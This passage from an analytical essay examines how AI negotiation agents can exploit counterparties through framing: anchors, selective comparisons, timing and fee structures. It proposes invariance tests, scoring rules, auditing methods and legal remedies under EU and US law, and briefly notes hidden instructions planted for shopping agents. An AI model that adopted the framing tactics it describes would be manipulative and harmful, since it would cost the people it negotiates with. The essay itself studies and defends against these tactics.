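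Suppose a company asks customers whether it may use their data, and 40% agree when they have to opt in while 65% agree when they have to opt out. If customers are randomly assigned a default, and making an option the default never makes anyone less likely to choose it, then 40% would agree either way, 35% would refuse either way and 25% follow the default. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same way under both defaults choose what they prefer. By that assumption, about 53% of these consistent customers (40 of the 75 in every 100) prefer to share their data.

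In the invented negotiation, 8% of suppliers accept 94 when they compare it with 100, and 69% do when they compare it with 90. By the same arithmetic, 8% would accept under either description, 31% would refuse under either, and the other 61% would accept only when comparing 94 with 90. About a fifth of the consistent suppliers prefer to accept, but the share among all suppliers could be anything from 8% to 69%. If some suppliers react against the frame, perhaps because they resent a buyer who mentions their alternative, that share could be anything from 0% to 77%.

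The consistent suppliers may not be typical, since they might have more experience or more money at stake. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people who are alike in such respects, or varying something that makes people more susceptible to the frame without changing what they want, such as time pressure or having to remember a ten-digit number. They apply their methods to employees whose firm changed whether it enrolled them in a pension plan by default. Under plausible assumptions, most employees preferred to be in the plan, but those likely to leave within two years were more likely than the others to prefer being out of it.

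Changing the frame can't expose a mistake that people make under every frame. A supplier that greatly overestimates its chance of a better offer will refuse an offer of 94 under both descriptions, and the method will count refusal as its preference.

All of this requires a record of which message each supplier saw. Salant and Rubinstein describe a shopper who weights each product's value by the number of advertisements for it. With enough advertising any product can win, so a list of this shopper's purchases carries no information without a record of the advertising. A company that stores only its price offers and the replies has the same gap in its records.

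### Four criteria for exploitation

The theory shows when a choice is weak evidence of a preference, but not whether someone exploited the supplier. People have suggested several ways to judge that, and the table applies four of them to the offer of 94 and to the offer of 88 that follows an opening at 80. The acceptance rates come from the invented curve used earlier.

| Criterion | 94, described as "4 above your best alternative" | 88, after an opening offer of 80 |
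|---|---|---|
| Acceptance reverses under another true frame | Exploitation: acceptance falls from 69% to 8% if the supplier compares it with 100 | Exploitation: acceptance falls from 83% to 31% if the supplier compares it with 90 |
| The deal is worse than the outside option | Fair: 4 better than selling at 90 | Exploitation: 2 worse than selling at 90 |
| The supplier later regrets the deal | Probably fair, unless the supplier learns what the manufacturer would have paid | Exploitation, once the supplier thinks of the 90 again |
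| The presentation was chosen for its effect, not its relevance | Exploitation, if the agent picked the wording by predicted acceptance | Exploitation, if the agent picked the opening that way |

Reversal is the easiest of these to measure, but it counts too much as exploitation. Even a mediator who mentions the 90 to save a deal at 94 that helps both companies would fail the test. Almost any deal would fail if the reviewer may use every true comparison. For example, a supplier that once got 107 during a shortage might refuse 104 when reminded of it. A reversal also doesn't show which of the two answers was the mistake.

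Comparing a deal with the supplier's outside option depends on the supplier's interests, not its psychology, and catches the worst case, in which the deal is worse than that option. But the test doesn't measure how the two sides divide the gain, so an agent that used a frame to pay 94 instead of 100 would pass. In Salant and Siegel's model, where buyers can return what they overpaid for, every sale that lasts would pass, including those where the frame raised the price. The test is also hard to apply when the outside option has no price. A party to a lawsuit has to guess what a court would award, and a reviewer can't easily value what a group member gets by rejecting a compromise statement.

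Later regret is an attractive test because the supplier judges the deal for itself after the frame has worn off. Salant and Siegel evaluate welfare by buyers' preferences at that point. But a supplier that never learns the manufacturer valued the goods at 110 has little reason to regret accepting 94, and one that still compares the price with the opening offer of 80 may stay pleased with 88. Regret can also follow a fair deal. If the market price jumps to 120 a month after signing, the supplier will wish it had waited, whatever the agent wrote.

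The criterion of effect without relevance comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. A frame puts no pressure on the supplier, and it need not trick a supplier who knows all three prices. Hidden influence, one version of bypassing reason, fits framing better because people seldom notice that a frame has affected them. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* rejects hidden influence as a general definition because some manipulation is open. In one example, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip.

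Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, which *Rethinking Manipulation* calls the "indifference view". On this view, a manipulator tries to influence people effectively and doesn't care whether the method shows them reasons. This suits a proposal generator better than the trickery account does. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the best-known trickery account depends on what the manipulator thinks are the proper norms for belief, desire or emotion, and a generator may have no view about those. The indifference view lets a reviewer look at how the system chooses its drafts. If it picks the draft with the highest predicted acceptance and nothing in its score depends on relevance, it is indifferent in the required sense, whether or not it has intentions.

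However, an effective comparison can also be relevant. The old contract is ending, so the 90 is a better guide than the 100 to whether the supplier should take 94 or nothing. A careful adviser might write the same sentence that the agent found by search. Under the criterion, the agent would be exploiting the supplier and the adviser would not, even though the supplier would read the same words and sign the same contract in both cases. Nor would the criterion count it as exploitation if a human buyer sincerely thought 80 was a fair opening offer and got a supplier to sign at 88.

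Of the four, comparison with the outside option is the best safeguard against serious harm, and the way a system chooses its drafts is a good reason to investigate it. But none of the four compares the terms the supplier got with the terms it would have got under another presentation. That comparison requires an experiment, and it is needed to distinguish the agent that cut its price to 94 from the mediator that proposed 94 all along.

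### The invariance test

In an invariance test, a researcher fixes the terms, writes two or more presentations of them, and lets chance decide which one each person sees. Any difference in acceptance that is too large to be luck is a presentation effect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

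Here p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates the researcher wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, known as its power. Telling 50% from 60% requires about 385 people per group, and halving the difference roughly quadruples that number. A difference as large as the one in the invented example, 8% against 69%, would require fewer than ten per group.

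A manufacturer with 60 suppliers could reliably detect only a huge effect, such as a rise from 50% to about 82%. The company that sells the buying agent to many manufacturers can detect smaller effects by combining their results. Its test will need more people if it compares many presentations, because with enough comparisons one will look effective by luck. Comparing ten alternatives with a standard message, using the usual strict correction for this, takes about 650 people per group.

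A test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. If exactly half of each group of 385 accepted, the true effect could still be as large as 7 percentage points in either direction. A developer who wants to claim that wording has little influence should state in advance the largest effect that counts as little, and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

### Splitting the change into terms and presentation

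The buying agent changes the price and the frame together, so an invariance test at a single price gives only part of the picture. Suppose the agent used to offer 100 and let suppliers compare it with their current price. It now offers 94 and mentions the 90. Acceptance has risen from 0.50 to 0.69, which looks like an improvement for everyone. To separate the two changes, a researcher needs four groups, one for each combination of price and frame:

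| Price | Acceptance, compared with 100 | Acceptance, compared with 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 94 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

If the researcher counts the price cut first, it lowers the starting value of 0.50 by 0.42, and the new frame then adds 0.61. If the researcher counts the frame first, it adds 0.38, and the price cut then subtracts 0.19. The result is 0.69 either way, but the amounts differ because the price cut does less damage once the supplier sees the offer as a gain.

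Neither order is more correct, so averaging the two is reasonable. The average is −0.30 for the terms and +0.49 for the presentation. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among the parties who contributed. With 100 suppliers in each of the four groups, the margin of error on each figure would be about 0.08.

The signs of the two parts matter more than the exact amounts. A negative terms part with a larger positive presentation part means the system offered people less acceptable terms and made up for it with the presentation. For the anchored offer of 88, again starting from 100, the terms part averages −0.32 and the presentation part +0.65. For the mediator that proposes 94 under both descriptions, the terms part is zero and the presentation part is +0.61. The presentation effect is large in all three cases, but only the buying agent used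 it to pay less.

This split between presentation and price still depends on the starting message. If that message already mentioned the 90, the agent's presentation part would be zero and the whole change would come from the price. Since no message is neutral, the reviewer has to choose a standard one, and should do so before seeing the results. That message could state the offer, the current price and the other buyer's price in a fixed order.

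### Why satisfied suppliers are weak evidence

People often don't notice that a system has steered them, so asking suppliers whether they are happy with the deal may not reveal exploitation, though it would be much cheaper than an experiment with four groups.

Satisfaction may also depend on the same reference point as the decision. If suppliers judge a deal afterwards as they did when they signed, the 88 after an opening at 80 feels like a gain of 8, and the 94 described as "4 above your best alternative" feels like a gain of 4. Suppliers would then report more satisfaction with the 88, even though it leaves them worse off than no deal. Real anchors often annoy people, so a survey might well detect a crude one, but it is less likely to detect a pleasant frame.

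Surveys also usually miss the people who refused, so a presentation that drives away the most sceptical suppliers could raise average satisfaction among those who remain. A better follow-up is to send each supplier the standard message a week after it signs and offer free cancellation. This records a choice instead of an opinion, although it has the same weaknesses as the regret criterion.

### Testing the model and the generator

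Developers can run an invariance test on the acceptance model itself by giving it the same terms in many wordings and recording how much its predictions change. The previous wording doesn't affect the next prediction unless the developers include it in the input, so they can test both frames without order effects. They can also test thousands of wordings in an afternoon and reserve human participants for the few that matter most.

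The test measures what the model predicts, which may differ from how people behave. A model that reads only the terms passes perfectly, even if suppliers react strongly to the agent's wording. An accurate model that reads the text should fail, because people do respond to wording. Exploitation depends on whether the generator uses that sensitivity.

Developers can measure the effect of presentation by fixing the terms and comparing a random draft with the one the generator selects. Suppose one draft in eight leads the supplier to compare 94 with 90, and the rest lead it to compare 94 with 100. A random draft would be accepted about 16% of the time, compared with 48% for the best of eight drafts, as ranked by an accurate model, and 68% for the best of 32. Because the terms are identical, the whole increase comes from presentation. Developers can estimate this increase first from the model's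 predictions and then by testing the drafts with people.

### Auditing for steering

An outsider may be unable to access the generator or run an experiment. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a way to detect steering from records of behaviour alone. They studied a choice task and a key-pressing task like the ones Dezfouli and colleagues had used to train an adversary to steer people.

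The researchers fitted neural networks with only four internal units to people's choices. A network this small can be mapped completely, including its fixed points, the states where it settles if the same event keeps happening. One fixed point describes the preference a person would drift towards after repeatedly choosing a particular option and getting nothing. It was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 under the adversary, so the preference had reversed. In the key-pressing task, the fixed point for holding back changed from −2.81 to +1.32.

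The proposed audit fits such a network to each user's history, finds this fixed point, and raises an alarm if it lies outside the range for people nobody is steering. The researchers also found that a person's fixed points before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The people who resisted the adversary, about 36%, had been close to indifferent between the options at the start. Such predictions could help an auditor protect the people most at risk or help a manipulator choose targets.

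The method audits reward schedules, not worded proposals. It needs a long series of choices by the same person, but a supplier renews its contract only about once a year. It also needs records from people nobody has steered, and those may not exist if a product has optimized its messages from the start. An unusual fixed point could also have an innocent cause, such as a real change in what the options are worth. A marketplace where the same traders haggle many times a day might supply enough data, but someone would first have to show that the method works on offers and messages.

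### Do two texts state the same terms?

Every invariance test assumes that only the presentation differs. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating presentation from terms by imagining that someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. If the supplier's lawyer decided instead, the supplier would still be paid after sixty days, so the payment date is one of the terms. An opening offer of 80 affects only whoever is deciding, so it is part of the presentation. The rule is less clear for a public compromise statement, because some signatories may care about its tone long after they sign. For them, the tone is part of what they are agreeing to. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will make this distinction differently.

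Two messages can also state the same terms but carry different information. A supplier who reads "4 above your best alternative" learns that the buyer knows about the 90, and may sensibly conclude that the buyer sees no need to go much higher. Some of the rise in acceptance would then be a reasonable response to that information. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. Researchers can deal with much of this by putting the same facts in every version. One message would say that 94 is 4 above the other buyer's price and 6 below the current one, and the other would give the two comparisons in reverse order. This isolates the effect of emphasis, but measuring what the agent gains by omitting a fact takes a separate test.

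For a price contract, developers can store the terms as a list of fields and generate every message from that list. The messages still need checking, because "payment on delivery" and "prompt payment" may come from the same field but mean different things to a court. A compromise statement has no such list. "The council should publish the figures" and "the council should consider publishing the figures" differ by one verb, but only the first commits the council to publication.

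One way to check whether two texts have the same terms is to give each to a different group of independent readers and ask both groups the same questions about what their text requires. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other think the council has to publish, the terms differ, even if the author didn't intend them to. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the terms are the same, because the readers may not have been asked about the clause that matters. If the check misses a difference in terms, the invariance test will count the effect of that difference as a presentation effect.

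## How can exploitation through framing be prevented, and at what cost?

A buying agent can use wording to win agreement without offering a better price, so the most direct defence is to let it choose only the terms. A separate program then puts them into a fixed template, such as "Price offered: 94. Current price: 100. Other buyer's price: 90. Payment after sixty days." ASTRA and NegoChat-A already choose their offers without comparing wordings, so this is practical to build.

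### Limits on the generator

The template still frames the offer, because some suppliers will focus on the 100 and others on the 90. If they split evenly, the agent's best price under the invented acceptance curve rises from 94 to about 99, and 63% of suppliers accept it.

Developers can get the same price by changing how the agent scores its offers. The agent estimates the chance of acceptance under each comparison and uses the average, so choosing the more persuasive comparison doesn't raise its score. A stricter rule uses only the estimate under the least favourable comparison. The agent then chooses its price as if every supplier compared the offer with 100, and its best price is 100.

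| Rule for choosing the price | Comparison in the message | Price | Suppliers who accept | Manufacturer's expected gain | Supplier's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 only | 94 | 69% | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| Average of both comparisons | Both, in a template | 99 | 63% | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Least favourable comparison | Both, in a template | 100 | 69% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Least favourable comparison | 90 only | 100 | 88% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

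Averaging costs the manufacturer about 4 per unit and doubles the supplier's gain. The two companies' combined gain falls from 13.8 to 12.6 because more negotiations fail. With the stricter rule and the template, the combined gain returns to 13.8, and the companies share it equally.

In the last row, the agent may mention only the 90, but it must fix the price first. Both companies do better than with the template, because the favourable wording saves deals and the agent can't use it to pay less. Developers may therefore do more good by keeping the wording from influencing the price than by banning persuasive wording. But the manufacturer would earn 11.0 without the rule and 8.8 with it, so it has a reason to switch the rule off. All these figures come from an invented curve, and nobody appears to have tested such rules in negotiations with people.

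Both scoring rules also depend on which comparisons the developers put on the list. If they add an opening offer of 80, low prices score better under the averaging rule, and the agent's best price falls to about 91. That offer doesn't affect the stricter rule, but very high comparisons do. If the list includes the price of 107 that the supplier once got during a shortage, the agent's best price under the stricter rule rises to about 106, which leaves the manufacturer only 4 per unit.

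A different rule requires every proposal to leave each party better off than its outside option. This blocks the offer of 88, and it stops a mediating system from proposing 89 when the goods are worth only 88 to the manufacturer. It does little to change how the parties share the gain. An agent still allowed to open at 80 would offer just over 90, which 88% of suppliers would accept. The manufacturer's expected gain would fall only from 18.3 to about 17.6, and the supplier would avoid a loss but gain almost nothing.

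The rule also needs an accurate figure for the outside option. The buying agent knows the figure is 90, but a mediating system would probably have to ask the supplier. A supplier that expects its answer to set a price floor has a reason to say 97. If the goods are worth 96 to the manufacturer, that exaggeration rules out any deal.

Developers who want natural prose can use one model to choose the terms and a second to turn them into a single message. The second model gets no feedback on whether the supplier accepted, so nothing rewards it for persuasive framing. The same division could work for a compromise statement, where a template would be too rigid. The first model would choose a list of commitments, and the second would write them up.

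The writer's habits can still affect the price. If it happens to stress the 90 so much that 70% of suppliers compare the offer with it, a price-setting model trained on their replies will learn to offer about 96. People can also undo the separation by hand. If the sales team tries two templates and keeps the one that closes more deals, it is selecting for presentation.

A strict rule can block deals that would help both sides. In the earlier case, where the goods are worth 96 to the manufacturer, a price of 94 would help both companies. But suppose a mediating system may propose only prices that have at least an even chance of acceptance under every comparison. The supplier would then need 100, which is more than the goods are worth to the manufacturer, so the system proposes nothing. The averaging rule doesn't help, because even a price of 96 has an average chance of acceptance of only 47%.

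This drawback is easier to justify for the buying agent, which would otherwise use a favourable frame to cut the price. A mediator that gains nothing from a low price could follow the outside-option rule and choose its wording more freely. A template also leaves no room for useful facts, such as five years of invoices paid on time, but a field for supporting documents would solve most of that problem.

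### Defences for the recipient

A supplier can't count on the other side to restrain its own agent, and knowing about the problem doesn't help much. Orr and Guthrie cite research in which people who knew about the effect of an anchor were no less influenced by it. General advice to concentrate did not improve people's judgement, and paying them for accurate estimates mostly failed to reduce anchoring. Warnings only partly protected most of the language models that bargained over Craigslist products.

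A more specific technique is to "consider the opposite", or look for reasons one's first judgement might be wrong. A supplier about to accept 94 would list reasons to refuse it. Orr and Guthrie call this the most successful mental exercise, but agree with the philosopher J.D. Trout that such exercises give only limited protection. Orr and Guthrie still found a correlation of 0.39 between the anchor and the outcome in one experiment that used counterarguments with 60 car mechanics and dealers.

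Thinking about a different number may work better. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which the side that made the first offer did better, whether it was the buyer or the seller. This advantage disappeared when the side receiving the offer focused on information that contradicted it: the opponent's alternatives to a deal in the first experiment, the opponent's reservation price (the worst price the opponent would accept) in the second, and the receiving side's own target in the third.

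"Disappeared" may be too strong. Orr and Guthrie list correlations of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.34 between the anchor and the outcome for the groups that had this information, each with only 16 to 20 people. None is statistically significant alone, but they average about 0.34, with a margin of error from roughly 0.07 to 0.57, so the anchors probably still had some influence.

A supplier that concentrates on its own minimum of 90 will find an offer of 94 attractive, as the agent intends. The supplier should instead think about its target, or about what the manufacturer would have to pay for the goods elsewhere. The agent can interfere with this by asking a considerate-sounding question, such as "How does our offer compare with the least you would take?", which directs the supplier's attention back to its minimum.

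Orr and Guthrie are more confident in changing the situation than in changing how people think. Trout gives an example of changing the situation: a rule that auditors may not work for the same bank for more than five years, which removes a source of bias instead of asking them to resist it. Orr and Guthrie recommend that negotiators look at statistics on similar deals before studying the details of the one on offer. A supplier could start with the prices in its last ten comparable contracts.

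The supplier's own software assistant could do this automatically. It would intercept the agent's message and restate the offer in a standard form, with the current price, the other buyer's price and recent prices side by side. The supplier would then no longer depend on the agent for the second comparison. The assistant would have to take these prices from the supplier's records, because a summary of the agent's message would leave out whatever the agent left out.

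The assistant can also be manipulated, because language models are susceptible to anchors and hidden instructions. An assistant that extracts the numbers with simple code and never bargains would be harder to attack. Presenting several comparisons also affects decisions unpredictably, because one supplier may settle on the 100 and another on the 90. Both suppliers are informed, but their choices still depend on the frame.

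Another option is a cooling-off period, which would let a supplier escape the harmful deal at 88 but would probably not change the one at 94. The period works less well if the supplier spends it rereading the original message, so it should begin with a neutral restatement of the offer.

A right to cancel can be expensive for the other side. The supplier could sign at 94, spend the week looking for a buyer at 96, and cancel if it found one. The manufacturer might respond by offering less. Making both sides wait before they sign avoids this problem, but either may then miss a deadline.

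### Does European law prohibit this?

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, prohibits some forms of manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
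3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The buying agent meets the first condition and may meet the second. According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases. Their examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", which draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. An agent that always mentions the 90 and never the 100 comes close to this. The prohibition doesn't require intent, and the guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because doing so exploits the human feedback used in training. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation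 if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A developer whose system picks the most persuasive of 32 drafts would have trouble arguing that any resulting manipulation was incidental.

The third condition is harder to meet. It excludes minor influence, and a rise in acceptance from 8% to 69% is hardly minor. But under the guidelines, the person's ability to decide must have fallen substantially, and a supplier who has all three prices can still compare them. The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people relevant and accurate information.

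Ordinary price framing will usually not meet the fourth condition. At 94 the supplier is better off than with its other buyer, and at 88 it loses 2 per unit, which would be significant only on a large contract. The guidelines consider how many people a system harms, but they also require the effect on each person to be material and significant. A generator that took 6 per unit from thousands of suppliers might therefore remain legal. The guidelines also describe the prohibition as protecting natural persons, so a company may not be able to rely on it.

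A settlement generator could come closer to breaking the prohibition. If it used framing to lead an injured person to accept a small fraction of what a court would probably award, the financial harm could well be significant. Fines for breaking the prohibition can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says the prohibition should be interpreted narrowly because the penalties are so severe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also finds that the threshold is high and has some "highly subjective elements". The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains.

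The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers but not businesses, requires only that a practice be likely to distort the average consumer's decision, not that it cause significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

The court considered framing directly in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian bank. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes how the bank gave people a contract for unrelated insurance while they were signing for a loan. They could refuse the insurance, but the Italian competition authority found that many thought the two came as a package. It fined the bank €4.7 million and demanded a seven-day cooling-off period between the two contracts. This would not have delayed the loan, which people often needed urgently.

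In November 2024 the court ruled that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But to find a practice unfair, a national court has to establish that it materially distorted behaviour in the particular situation, not just that it risked causing bias. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, adds that offering the two products together is not always unfair, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. An authority that has found a practice unfair may require a cooling-off period unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

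Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently. An invariance test could provide some of the evidence the court asks for. It might not settle a case, because the law doesn't define the average consumer statistically and a judge still has to decide how that person would typically react.

### Proposed European rules and American law

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. In early December the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission estimates that the act could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, as Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports.

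The proposal would ban "dark patterns", online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts 52 practices that would be unfair in every case, including ten dark patterns such as false claims that a product is about to sell out. A true comparison with another buyer's price doesn't clearly match these examples, so a court would probably have to judge it under the general rules. The supplier couldn't rely on those rules, because the proposal covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, as Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes.

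William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a provision useful to consumers, under which courts and authorities could order a company to disclose how an online practice is designed and works. An investigator could then find out whether a generator had chosen its message based on how likely people were predicted to accept it, which a reader can't tell from the message.

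The proposal would also regulate AI agents that make contracts for consumers. If the provider of such an agent gets paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase. This would help against an assistant that favours sponsored deals. However, William Fry points out that the ban on dark patterns doesn't mention merchants who manipulate the agent itself, for example with hidden instructions on a product page. The proposal wouldn't require merchants to deal with consumers' agents either, so a merchant might be able to turn away an assistant that restated the merchant's offers.

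The United States relies mainly on general consumer law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Either would be hard to show if the consumer had all the figures and only the framing was at issue. California's privacy law is stricter about the use of personal data, because it does not treat agreement obtained through a dark pattern as consent.

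### What the agent can still do when its wording is fixed

Even if every message follows a template, the agent may control how the negotiation unfolds. The table shows what it could do while still aiming for a price of 94.

| Channel | What the agent could do | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order of issues | Settle the price before mentioning that payment will take sixty days | Present all the issues together, in random order |
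| Timing | Send the offer an hour before the other buyer's bid expires | Require a minimum time to reply |
| Options shown | Put a clearly worse draft at 88 next to the 94 | Show only options that one side might sensibly choose |
| Status quo | Treat silence as agreement to renew at 94 | Treat silence as refusal |
| Structure of the price | Offer 100 and deduct a handling fee of 6 | Convert every offer to one total price |

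Several of these channels have affected people's choices in experiments or real markets. Timing affected choices in the reward-schedule experiments, and order did in the zoo negotiation. The Italian authority objected to the timing of Compass Banca's insurance offer, not to its wording.

Framing through the structure of the price is the hardest kind to prevent, because a generator can do it by choosing terms alone, with no control over the text. If suppliers look mainly at the headline price, a terms-only acceptance model will learn that they accept 100 minus a fee of 6 more often than a flat 94, and the generator can exploit this. Converting both offers to a total of 94 solves the problem when the fee is certain, but conversion is harder when the deduction depends on something uncertain, such as late delivery.

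Defaults are also hard to classify as either terms or presentation. If silence counts as agreement, not replying changes the supplier's rights, but a busy supplier may see only a message it didn't answer. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some consumer versions of this tactic, such as pre-ticked boxes and items added automatically to a shopping basket.

Closing all these channels would also make a negotiator less useful. An agent that brings up payment dates early may discover that the supplier values prompt payment, which makes possible a trade that benefits both companies. Discussing terms in random order keeps the agent from choosing the sequence that lowers the price most, but it also delays some of these discoveries. Developers could let the agent ask about priorities in any order, as long as it then presents the complete offer in the standard form and gives the supplier time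 to answer.
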